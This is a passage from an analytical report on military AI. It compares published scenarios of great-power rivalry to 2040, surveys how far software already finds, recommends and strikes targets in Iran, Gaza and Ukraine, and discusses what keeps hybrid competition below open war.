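In guarded opportunism, AI makes armed forces faster and lets them handle more information, but adversaries don't feel more threatened than before. Existing rules of engagement still hold. Cable cuts, break-ins at data centres and disinformation become routine, and Russia keeps sabotaging infrastructure in Europe. Kunertova expects better engineering and better-trained staff to shorten the time it takes to detect an attack, trace it and recover. The weak point is political, because NATO relies on its member countries for some kinds of cyber operation, and a response may have to wait for a national government while the crisis develops. Adversaries also tell NATO publics that the alliance is building "killer robots". This scenario is close to controlled hybrid competition and shows one of its drawbacks, which is that giving people the power to refuse dangerous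 steps also lets them delay necessary ones.

The Air Force's continued-growth future also leads to restraint, but in a different way. Public fear of autonomous weapons leads the United States to join the United Nations treaty on human control in the early 2030s, which covers the tactical and operational decisions behind every physical attack. Software proposes courses of action, and commanders issue the orders. The great powers avoid fighting each other directly, mostly because the consequences of escalation would be too severe.

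But rivals in the same future flout the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the scenario gives no reason why they would respect a newer treaty on autonomy and no indication of whether they have joined it. The great powers also fight more proxy wars, some of which serve as tests for new weapons. The rivalry is therefore "controlled" only in how the great powers treat each other, since it already means war for people in the countries where they test the weapons.

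Two other scenarios describe a similar rivalry to those at this end of the range but don't cover autonomous military AI. In Colmenares-Zapata's "Masters of Cyberspace, Peace in the Stars", cyberwar largely replaces conventional fighting. In the National Intelligence Council's "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China both prosper and compete for leadership of a divided world. Neither scenario specifies whether a person would have to approve a strike if peace failed.

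The National Intelligence Council was more concerned about low-level conflict in *The Future of the Battlefield*, which points out that governments using deniable methods assume the other side will choose not to escalate. Neither side can be sure of this once state-backed contractors have died in a battle or a cyberattack has disrupted an election. On this view, guarded opportunism could look stable for years because each side keeps guessing right.

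### Machines that choose targets while the peace holds

The Air Force's transformational future scenario is the best published example of rivalry that stays limited while machines take over many decisions. Factories in orbit produce munitions, autonomous systems assess and select targets, and strikes land within seconds. Some space platforms respond to threats with little human input or authority. Yet the great powers do not fight openly, because their weapons are too lethal. They form blocs like those of the Cold War, and conflict continues in the grey zone.

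Air & Space Forces Magazine summarised this future as one in which humans are out of the loop, but the Air Force used that phrase for tasks such as scheduling flights and maintenance. The Air Force's account of weapons also largely removes humans from the loop, though it does not establish that nobody could intervene. In cyber operations, human judgment comes earlier. Commanders choose a course of action after wargames, legal review and estimates of the damage to civilians, and the operation then runs too fast for them to change it much. As with the loitering munition, a person has approved the attack but can do little if the situation has changed since the legal review.

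This peace looks fragile because warning times fall from minutes to seconds and the fear of a first strike grows. Deterrence would then have to work on the software as well as on the leaders, but the Air Force does not explain why it would work on software.

In the constrained future, American politicians refuse to let the military make full use of automated defences because of the risk to civilians, while competitors accept no such limit. The four-way matrix of intensity and delegation does not cover this unequal delegation, because its "humans kept" category applies to both rivals at once. If only one side removes its people, the other has to decide whether its restraint still protects anyone or only slows its own defences. The Air Force expects a stalemate in this future because each side can keep the other's forces out, with oceans serving as the trenches did in the First World War.

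People keep control in the collapse future mainly because the machines stop working. Storms and space debris cut communications, false data fills the sensor networks, and the Air Force goes back to manual maintenance and supply. Small units act on general orders because headquarters often cannot reach them. Delegation to machines depends on chips, electricity and satellites, and it can be reversed.

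### Open war at machine speed

None of the Air Force's four futures contains an open war between great powers. Kunertova's "brave new world" scenario comes closest to total algorithmic warfare. In it, AI brings a real advantage, adversaries feel threatened by it, and armed forces adopt it faster than they train people to use it. Flash wars between autonomous systems become more likely.

In this scenario, removing the human operator from drones indirectly helps create demand for nuclear weapons. Jamming stops a drone that needs a radio link or satellite navigation, so armies build drones that need neither. Their opponents then look for ways to destroy the drones' electronics, first with microwaves and lasers and eventually with small nuclear weapons designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable circuits over a wide area. Some governments resume explosive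 nuclear tests, more countries build such weapons, and many experts, in Russia and elsewhere, regard a nuclear pulse as a kind of electronic warfare.

Kunertova's own findings count against this chain. She concludes that military AI does not make the use of these tailored nuclear weapons more likely, and the experts at her workshop thought a nuclear pulse was the least probable response to a drone attack. Brave new world describes what would have to change for them to be wrong. One possible change is already visible in Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which explicitly counts drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Even so, NATO in this scenario is constantly on the edge of an escalation spiral but does not enter a long open war.

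Colmenares-Zapata's scenario "Digital Supremacy and the Conquest of Space" comes closest to total algorithmic warfare. Armed satellites, orbital combat stations and bases on the Moon and Mars lead to an unprecedented military escalation. AI speeds up logistics and helps each side respond in real time, but the scenario does not specify whether an officer approves the response. In the opposite scenario, "Land Battles and Technology on Hold", war spreads on Earth and in space with little use of AI, which has stagnated.

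The National Intelligence Council's companion papers are more useful than any of the scenarios for picturing the fighting itself. *The Future of the Battlefield* says that by 2040 some countries may not care about keeping humans in firing decisions, and that autonomous weapons could then choose their own targets. A war between large powers might be extremely violent from the first minutes and still drag on without a result. The companion paper *International* forecasts that faster escalation will increase the pressure to delegate or automate some decisions. It also forecasts that advanced weapons will matter less in a long war, as both sides lose expensive systems and use up munitions they cannot quickly replace. Total algorithmic warfare might therefore slow down after its opening weeks, unless factories can produce cheap autonomous weapons as fast as the war destroys them.

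The lack of a full match does not show that such a war is improbable. *International* judges that major powers will probably try to avoid full-scale war, but that the risk of one starting through miscalculation, or because neither side will compromise, is likely to rise. An air force planning for 2040 may also be reluctant to publish a scenario in which deterrence, its main task, has failed.

### A race for an advantage that does not exist

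Kunertova calls her third future "minority report." In it, AI gives nobody a decisive military advantage, but governments believe it does or soon will, and they race for fear of falling behind. Officials announce breakthroughs, companies advertise revolutionary models, and strategists argue about next year's weapons while paying little attention to what armies have in service. Nuclear powers start to read routine exercises as cover for a machine-speed first strike. They see an improvement in a rival's reconnaissance as a threat to their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (second-strike capability). Leaders rush fully autonomous prototypes forward before safety evaluations are finished.

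This scenario resembles neither controlled hybrid competition nor total algorithmic warfare. The rivals delegate more to machines, even though this does not help them fight. They also come closer to war despite little change in the balance of power.

An example with invented numbers shows why it deserves its own category. Two governments each believe that fielding autonomous weapons while the other waits gains 10 points, and that waiting while the other fields them loses 10. If both field them, the advantages cancel. A government that rushes the weapons into service also loses 3 points through accidents and spending. If the rival waits, fielding yields 7 (10 − 3) and waiting yields 0. If the rival fields, fielding yields −3 and waiting yields −10. Fielding looks better in both cases, so both governments do it, and each ends up 3 points worse off than if both had waited.

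If independent tests revealed the true size of the advantage to everyone, the race could end in minority report but not in brave new world. In brave new world the advantage really is 10, so each government still does better by fielding, whatever the other does, and only an agreement that both can verify would stop them. The reason to race disappears in minority report because the advantage is zero, and a government that fields loses 3 points while one that waits loses nothing, whatever its rival does.

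In keeping with this logic, Kunertova wants commanders, politicians and the public to understand how people evaluate AI models and how far a laboratory result is from proof in the field. She describes such literacy as an instrument of restraint. In the minority report scenario, however, the leading AI countries are reluctant to adopt open measures of readiness. Another of her recommendations works against that restraint. She advises NATO to keep its sensitive AI systems opaque so that adversaries cannot judge what an attack on them would achieve. That might protect the systems, but it would also keep a rival from discovering that there is little to fear.

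History supports taking the minority report seriously. *The Future of the Battlefield* notes that new military technologies have often won great acclaim and then had little effect in battle, and that leaders who thought they had war-winning technologies have sometimes been wrong. It gives gunpowder as a counterexample, so history alone cannot show which kind of technology AI is.

The Minority Report and Brave New World scenarios would be hard to tell apart while either is under way, because both would bring rising budgets, confident speeches and new autonomous units. Realistic exercises that set units with AI against equally trained units without it would be a much better guide, particularly if they included jamming and unfamiliar tactics. But their results would go out of date, since a weapon that offers nothing in 2028 might work in 2034. A government that was right to call the race hype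 in 2028 could therefore still regret having stayed out of it.

### How fast AI improves

The Air Force's continued-growth future still has only narrow AI in 2040, meaning systems that each handle one kind of problem well. Self-driving cars fill the streets, and software plans military operations. In its transformational future, quantum computers let AI run through thousands of possible outcomes in seconds. AI progresses slowly in half of Colmenares-Zapata's futures. In "Echoes of Demilitarization and Digital Protection", ethical concerns and high costs hold AI back, and in "Land Battles and Technology on Hold", AI has stagnated.

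That matrix ties the pace of technology to the character of the rivalry. One end of its digital axis stands for advanced technology for manipulating data and the other for its absence, so both futures with advanced AI also involve digital conflict. The matrix therefore has no cell for a world in which AI improves quickly and the United States and China agree on rules for cyberspace, and a small state that planned with it would not examine that case.

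The National Intelligence Council's analysts wrote in 2021 that AI does well on clearly bounded tasks but makes mistakes when the input is confusing or unexpected. They could imagine autonomous weapons shutting down in the chaos of combat, wandering off or attacking their own side. AI has improved a great deal since then, but enemies will still try to confuse it, so better performance in peacetime is only partly reassuring.

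Kunertova's matrix depends less on the pace of research because its axis is military advantage rather than technical progress. Fast progress could lead to "guarded opportunism" or "brave new world" if one side absorbs AI better than the other. It could also lead to "minority report" if all sides get similar systems at about the same time or their armed forces never learn to use them well.

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match skilled people in most intellectual work. Suppose, for illustration, that one group expects this in 2030 and another in 2047. If armed forces need eight years to bring such systems into regular use, they would have them in 2038 or 2055. Kunertova's study covers a period that ends two years before 2038. The Air Force's and Colmenares-Zapata's scenarios extend that far, but neither set includes a future in which general AI does the work of a headquarters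 staff. Planners who think the 2038 date has even a modest chance therefore need at least one more scenario. If 2055 is right, general AI would arrive after the period covered by every set, and the futures with narrow or stalled AI would look the most realistic.

The scenarios do not consistently pair faster AI progress with more war. Advanced AI accompanies an uneasy peace in "guarded opportunism" and in the Air Force's transformational future, but severe escalation in "brave new world". Stalled AI accompanies war in "Land Battles and Technology on Hold". This is weak evidence that AI progress and war are unrelated in reality, because a scenario matrix includes every combination by design, whether or not it is likely. The scenarios do show that experienced planners could write a coherent story for each combination.

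### Whose futures these are

Three of the four sets come from the United States or from work for NATO. The fourth comes from Ecuador and appeared in a journal published by a Moscow university. None represents the view of a Chinese, Russian or Indian planning staff, which is a serious gap because half of Kunertova's matrix consists of what an adversary perceives. Her experts, who met in Washington, may have judged Russian fears correctly, but their agreement with one another would not show that they had. A Chinese set might well use different axes, such as whether Beijing can obtain advanced chips despite American restrictions.

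Writers' nationality also affects which country holds back in their scenarios. In the Air Force's constrained future, the United States limits automated defences for ethical reasons and its competitors do not. But the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 allows for fully autonomous systems, and a planner in Beijing who read it could write the same scenario with the roles reversed.

The American intelligence agencies are unlikely to publish another set of scenarios soon. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced cuts that would leave her office, ODNI, with about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 in February, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). In a fact sheet, ODNI accused the Strategic Futures Group, which had written Global Trends every four years, of pushing a partisan agenda. Straight Arrow News'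 *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports the official complaint that the draft 2025 edition broke professional standards, and the view of former officials that its treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. The 2021 edition, written before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, is therefore the last.

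## Which military decisions machines already make

In late 2026, software finds targets and suggests how to attack them, and some drones finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. The public evidence is uneven. Only accounts from a war show that anyone has used a capability in combat, and these usually come from the side that used it. Press reports often rely on weaker evidence, such as a parade, a factory opening or a manufacturer's figures, to claim that an army has a capability.

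### Finding and identifying targets

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Maven's computer-vision models scan drone and satellite footage and put a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels.

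Users see the results on the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform from the data company Palantir. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), every US combatant command uses the platform, and commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with targets already marked. CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 users is less solid, because it starts from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

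American forces had used Maven in war zones for eight years before they attacked Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, uses a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to date the software's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, a decision he would not have faced without the software. A survivor says the men inside were farm labourers, which the US military disputes.

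According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The data are at least two years old, and CSIS says the platform has improved dramatically since 2024. But camouflage remains a problem. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the enemy hides them.

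The head of US Air Force special operations credits AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). That leaves almost no time for a person to check a warning. The risk is easier to accept here than in targeting, because a false warning may only send the crew on a detour.

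The Pentagon also planned to take people out of the production of some intelligence. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* quotes an official named Whitworth as saying that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to military commands. 3DTested is a minor trade site, and the plan may not have been carried out. If it was, the first person to look critically at a report might be the officer deciding whether to act on it.

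### Recommending strikes

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented case of large-scale AI-supported targeting. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and a White House tally gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) breaks down a little under 40% of that total into more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

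To plan a strike in the Maven Smart System, a user selects a target that the software has detected. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Klare reports that commanders could also ask Claude, Anthropic's language model, for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from this work and turned to its competitors.

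The saving in staff may be as important as the saving in time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. But it compares exercises with a war, and exercises have fewer surprises.

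Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, insists that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when. Klare is more doubtful and writes that officers "supposedly" review every target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who calls the time operators have for review "exceedingly small". Neither Feldstein nor Cooper said how many minutes that is.

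The published totals cannot settle the disagreement. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the invented figure used earlier, the daily average needs 57 hours of work, or about seven officers on eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would need 21 officers. A large headquarters could provide that many, and it could check a fixed site such as a bunker weeks before the war. Review becomes a formality if the work falls on two or three people, or if most targets appear an hour before the strike. Judging whether officers checked the targets properly would require knowing how many reviewers there were, how long they spent and what share of targets they rejected. But Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon declined to give the outlet specific examples of what Maven produced in the war, and Al-Monitor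 (2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance.

The Pentagon has released data on usage instead. Classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next during the campaign, according to Breaking Defense, and peak daily use of its language models rose by 4,425%. On one day, users went through about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that such models process. Staff clearly relied on the models, but the same tools also summarise reports and do routine office tasks, so the totals do not measure how much of the use was for choosing targets.

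It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people on the first day.

No system of this kind decides whether destroying more targets will win the war. Sources that O'Connor cites say Cooper had told the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still striking US forces in late November. Feldstein argues that leaders confused speed and scale with victory, and that the machines took over the part of the job that is easiest to count.

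Israel used software to recommend targets before the United States did so on this scale. Two of its systems, Gospel and Lavender, combine intelligence to generate recommendations, according to the Washington Institute. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although it made errors as much as 10% of the time. That rate is not comparable with Maven's 60% accuracy, which is for labelling objects in images. Lavender's rate is for deciding whether someone is a Hamas target, which is harder for an outsider to verify. The public knows about Lavender's use mainly through journalism, not official figures.

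Other states are gaining access to similar tools. NATO allies use the Maven Smart System, and Central Command reportedly used a similar system to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthis in Yemen. The United States is also making Maven permanent. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) describes a March order to make it a formal programme with stable funding by the end of September. The US budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management system.

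Software that plans a whole operation is harder to judge than software that plans a single strike. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a design for a system that would analyse the mission, write several plans and test them in simulated battles. Two of them work for South Korea's defence ministry and its weapons research agency. Even they say secrecy makes it difficult to assess how mature other countries' systems are.

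### Guiding a weapon to its target

In Ukraine, automation is most advanced in the last stretch of a drone's flight. An operator normally steers a small attack drone by watching its camera, but Russian jamming cuts the picture just as the drone gets close. Guidance software lets the drone complete its mission by locking on to a target in the image and steering towards it without further instructions. An analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment described this use in the Ukrainian news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026). His account is stronger evidence than a demonstration because it comes from a unit at war.

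Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold in 2026. It does not give the starting number, so the scale of the increase is unclear. The ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, also tested drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. According to prm.ua, a Ukrainian outlet, the operator gave up all control once the drone had locked on. Six of the seven systems passed, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents.

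The ministry maintains that a human still decides to carry out each strike. Under the test conditions, little time may remain after that decision. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. An operator with a working link could abort in that time if a bus pulled up beside the vehicle, but could not if the link were jammed.

People delegate much more to a drone that searches an area and picks a vehicle to attack than to one that finishes an attack on a vehicle a person has picked. The sources differ on how often Ukrainian drones pick their own targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that they are increasingly able to do so when jamming prevents direct control. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator could guide a drone to an area, where it would search for the target alone.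 But he considers it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, because a drone that makes an error on a 200-kilometre flight could threaten friendly troops or civilians. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. These accounts are compatible if some drones have the ability but most units do not rely on it.

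Air defence has moved in the same direction. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that an interceptor drone had shot down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone used by Russia, with 95% of the process automated. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that the manufacturer went from prototype to combat in less than a year. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* explains that the operator chooses a target from a live display and orders the strike, and the interceptor does the rest. The 95% figure depends on how the minister's staff counted the steps. Choosing the target could be one step in twenty and still be the only one that requires judgement about whether to use force. In BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian deputy minister said that fully automated interceptors did not exist yet, although some devices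 had parts of the technology.

The manufacturers' figures are the weakest evidence, but they help explain why guidance software is spreading. In United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*, the head of the company that makes one guidance module says the module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds only 10% to the cost. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target one time in five, so each hit costs $2,500. If the module doubled the hit rate and raised the drone's price to $550, each hit would cost $1,375. An army short of money would buy the module even if the true gain were well below the claim.

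Russia has followed a similar path with its Lancet drone, which human pilots controlled at first but now has autonomous targeting features. Two US officials say in *Mutually automated destruction*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Indian Express, that Russia is building Lancets that can circle and pick targets by themselves. They did not say how many exist or whether any has struck a target it chose. Russia's earlier efforts are a reason for caution. In 2014 its planners aimed to make 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025, but an unmanned armoured vehicle that Russia tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed targets.

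### Coordinating groups of drones and flying combat aircraft

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several drone models that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind and pressed US companies to speed up. In March 2026 the defence company Anduril began making the Fury, a self-flying combat aircraft, at a factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

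The parade shows that China has built the aircraft, and the factory shows that the United States is building some, but neither shows how well the software flies in combat or whether a person would approve each shot. The Washington Institute says Anduril's Lattice software combined sensor data and supported autonomous operations in the Iran war, but "autonomous operations" could mean anything from navigation to attack.

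Public displays of drone swarms can be equally misleading. At an air show in Zhuhai in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison, and a separate animated film showed them destroying a missile launcher. Drones can fly in formation by following preprogrammed routes. To attack together, they would have to divide the targets among themselves and adjust when the enemy shot some down. The two US officials say China is now developing systems with which dozens of drones could coordinate an attack without human input. The officials are anonymous and are describing a rival's research while the Pentagon is asking for more money. Their claim is a reason to watch for tests, but it doesn't prove that a working swarm exists.

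The Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget. Some researchers think China spends a similar amount, but the budgets are hard to compare because both countries classify much of this spending.

### Cyber operations

Much less is public about whether people or machines make the decisions in cyber operations. Semafor describes Iranian operations as "supercharged" by American models such as ChatGPT. This seems to mean that people used a model as an assistant, but it doesn't make clear whether any model chose a victim or launched an attack without approval.

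Tests can measure what a model is able to do, but not what an armed force lets it do. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs frontier models against simulated networks to see how far they get without human help. To succeed, a model has to link many steps, from finding a weakness to moving between machines. A real military network may be harder because it has unfamiliar equipment and defenders who react. Even an agency with a very capable model might require an officer's signature before the model damages anything.

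### Nuclear warning and launch

Computers have helped watch for nuclear attacks for decades. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an apparent American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to believe it. He judged the alarm false and did not alert his superiors.

In 2024 the United States and China declared that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Indian Express calls this the only major accord between them on AI weaponry. It is not binding, and Russia has made no such commitment. It also allows much of the work before a launch order to be automated. Software could interpret the radar data, estimate the size of an attack and rank the possible replies. A president might then have a few minutes to accept or reject its assessment. Nuclear states publish too little about their warning systems for outsiders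 to know how much of this work modern AI does.

### Where each decision stands

The table places decisions, not machines, on the scale from human in the loop to human out of the loop.

| Decision | Position in late 2026 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and labelling targets | In the loop for any strike that follows, though software often sees the target first | Strong for American use, with dated accuracy figures |
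| Recommending strikes | In the loop formally; the quality of review is uncertain | Strong on the number of targets in Iran, weak on how officers checked them |
| Finishing an attack on a target a person chose | In the loop at the choice, on the loop while the link works, out of it after jamming | Good for Ukraine, but without totals |
| Searching for and choosing a target after losing the link | Out of the loop | Press and expert accounts from Ukraine; officials' claims about Russia |
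| Coordinating an attack by many drones | Out of the loop in the system China is reportedly developing | Anonymous officials, displays and films |
| Carrying out a cyberattack | Unknown | Reports of AI assistance, and tests in simulated networks |
| Launching nuclear weapons | In the loop by declaration in the United States and China | A non-binding statement, with none from Russia |

The second row is the hardest to categorize. An officer who rejects a fifth of the software's recommendations plays a real part in the decision, while one who has never rejected any may not. Official statements would describe both as a human making the final decision. Shabibi notes that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms is still classified, nine years after the first.

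For drones, even secret records may not contain the evidence. A jammed drone cannot send back its last images, so its operator may not know what it hit. People on the ground can see what it hit, but they don't know whether anyone was still watching through the drone's camera when it dived.

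## Controlled hybrid competition and what would keep it controlled

Controlled hybrid competition depends on rivals being able to convince each other that an unintended strike was an accident. A government that cannot find out what its own drone hit will struggle to do this. Each side must also keep the harm it does below the level the other would treat as open war, and understand what the other will not tolerate and what it will not do. Their communication channels must work in a crisis, and people must continue to make the gravest decisions.

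Each condition could fail in the island incident. If a jammed drone falls on a ferry and kills sixty passengers, the garrison's government may find the harm too great to ignore, even if it believes that nobody intended it. If the claimant doesn't know whether the garrison's missile batteries need an officer's approval to fire, it has to plan as though they don't, and may strike them first. A working channel can still go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. And if the batteries fire without an officer's approval, they could start a war that neither side's minister chose.

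The conditions partly support one another. A telephone call can correct a misread limit, and an officer who can wait gives ministers time to make that call. Removing people from the decision does the widest damage because it also leaves no time to call.

### Why rivals might stop short of war

Nuclear weapons give great powers the strongest reason to limit their rivalry, but they also encourage smaller attacks. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described this effect in 1965, and later writers named it the stability-instability paradox. The more confident both sides are that neither would start a nuclear war, the safer each may feel in starting a smaller conflict. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized heights on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought to recover them but forbade its air force to cross the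 line.

The paradox depends on how likely leaders think it is that a small attack will lead to nuclear war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains 5 points from an act of sabotage and would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. The gain exceeds the expected loss as long as the chance that the sabotage leads to nuclear war is below 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is 2 points, so the government goes ahead. If automated forces raise the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10 points and a well-informed government stops. A government that still believes the old figure carries on, and after 300 such acts the chance of at least one nuclear war is about 26%, rather than the 6% it would expect. Automation could therefore make rivals more cautious, but only if they notice that it has raised the risk.

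Trade is a weaker restraint. The European powers traded heavily with one another but still went to war in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence keeps the peace only while a government expects the trade to continue. Japan depended on American oil in 1941, and the US embargo gave it a reason to attack before its stocks ran out. On this argument, any export control that leads a rival to do without a supplier also removes one of the rival's reasons for restraint. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy under licence because it is trying to build its own.

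Rivals can also agree on limits without negotiating, which the economist Thomas Schelling called tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Each side looks for a limit that the other will find obvious, and simple limits are easier to find than complicated ones. Enemies can arrive at "no gas" separately, but "some gas" would need an agreement on how much, where and against whom. "No missile without an officer's approval" is just as simple as "no gas", but violations are harder to detect. Soldiers under a gas attack know that the enemy has used gas, while a missile looks the same to its target whether or not an officer approved it.

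### Thresholds set by means or by effects

A threshold can depend on the means a state uses or on the effects it causes. The nuclear threshold depends on means, since a government would cross it by exploding a small nuclear weapon over empty sea, even if nobody died. NATO's threshold for cyberattacks depends more on effects. The alliance has declared that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, but it decides case by case which attacks are serious enough.

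Thresholds based on means are easier to recognise than those based on effects, but a rival can get round them by using a means that nobody has listed. Thresholds based on effects avoid this problem because they cover any means, but attackers cannot always control the effects. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread beyond the attackers' control to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and the White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

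A ban on autonomous weapons would set a threshold based on the means a state uses, but Kunertova's experts thought that governments respond to effects. If the experts are right, a state that quietly broke the ban without killing anyone might provoke no response. That would make immediate war less likely but the ban harder to enforce.

### How much pressure fits below open war

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is the best available test of how much pressure a rival will tolerate. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, reported in August 2025 that suspected and confirmed Russian sabotage operations there had almost quadrupled from 2023 to 2024. CSIS, in a separate count, found that they had nearly tripled. No NATO member responded with armed force, so an increase of that size was evidently not enough to cause a war.

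The figures are weaker evidence of how Europe would react to a further increase. They count operations rather than harm, and the harm was limited partly because many operations went badly. IISS found that Russia had recruited foreigners online after European governments expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers, and that these recruits were often poorly trained. Europe's patience with a failed arson attack is weak evidence of how it would react if an attack succeeded.

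In July 2024 incendiary parcels caught fire at air freight centres in Leipzig and Birmingham, and German officials later concluded that one could have brought down an aircraft. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that senior American officials had called their Russian counterparts and warned that the United States would hold Russia responsible for mass casualties. The officials defined the threshold by an attack's effects and conveyed it privately to make it clear to Russia. The warning seems to have worked, although Russia may have had other reasons to stop sending parcels.

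Restrictions on chips are a more open form of pressure. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China has applied similar pressure through its control of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on them after Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year, which was possible because each knew exactly what the other had done and how to undo it.

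States can attack data, and they can also stage attacks to collect it. The claimant may have sent the forty drones near the island to be jammed, so that a ship further out could record which radars switched on, which frequencies they used, and how long the garrison took to react. Those recordings would help train the software for the next attempt. The garrison could deny the claimant this data by keeping some of its equipment switched off, but it would then have fewer means of stopping the drones.

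Damage to undersea cables is much harder to bargain over. Cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents, and a ship can cut one by dragging its anchor. After the tanker *Eagle S* damaged a power cable and several data cables between Finland and Estonia in December 2024, Finland boarded the ship and prosecuted three of its officers. A Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction. The officers denied intent, and no government had admitted ordering the damage. Deniability protects an attacker from retaliation, but it also stops the attack from working as a message, because the victim can't tell what the attacker wants or whether the damage was deliberate.

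### How AI strains the bargain

Cheap software and drones remove one limit on hybrid attacks, the supply of competent people. Hegseth told officers at Quantico that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision strike, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). He was arguing for more drones, but the point also applies to Russia's poorly trained saboteurs. For a cyberattack, a government could replace many of them with software, though it would still need somebody to plant a parcel.

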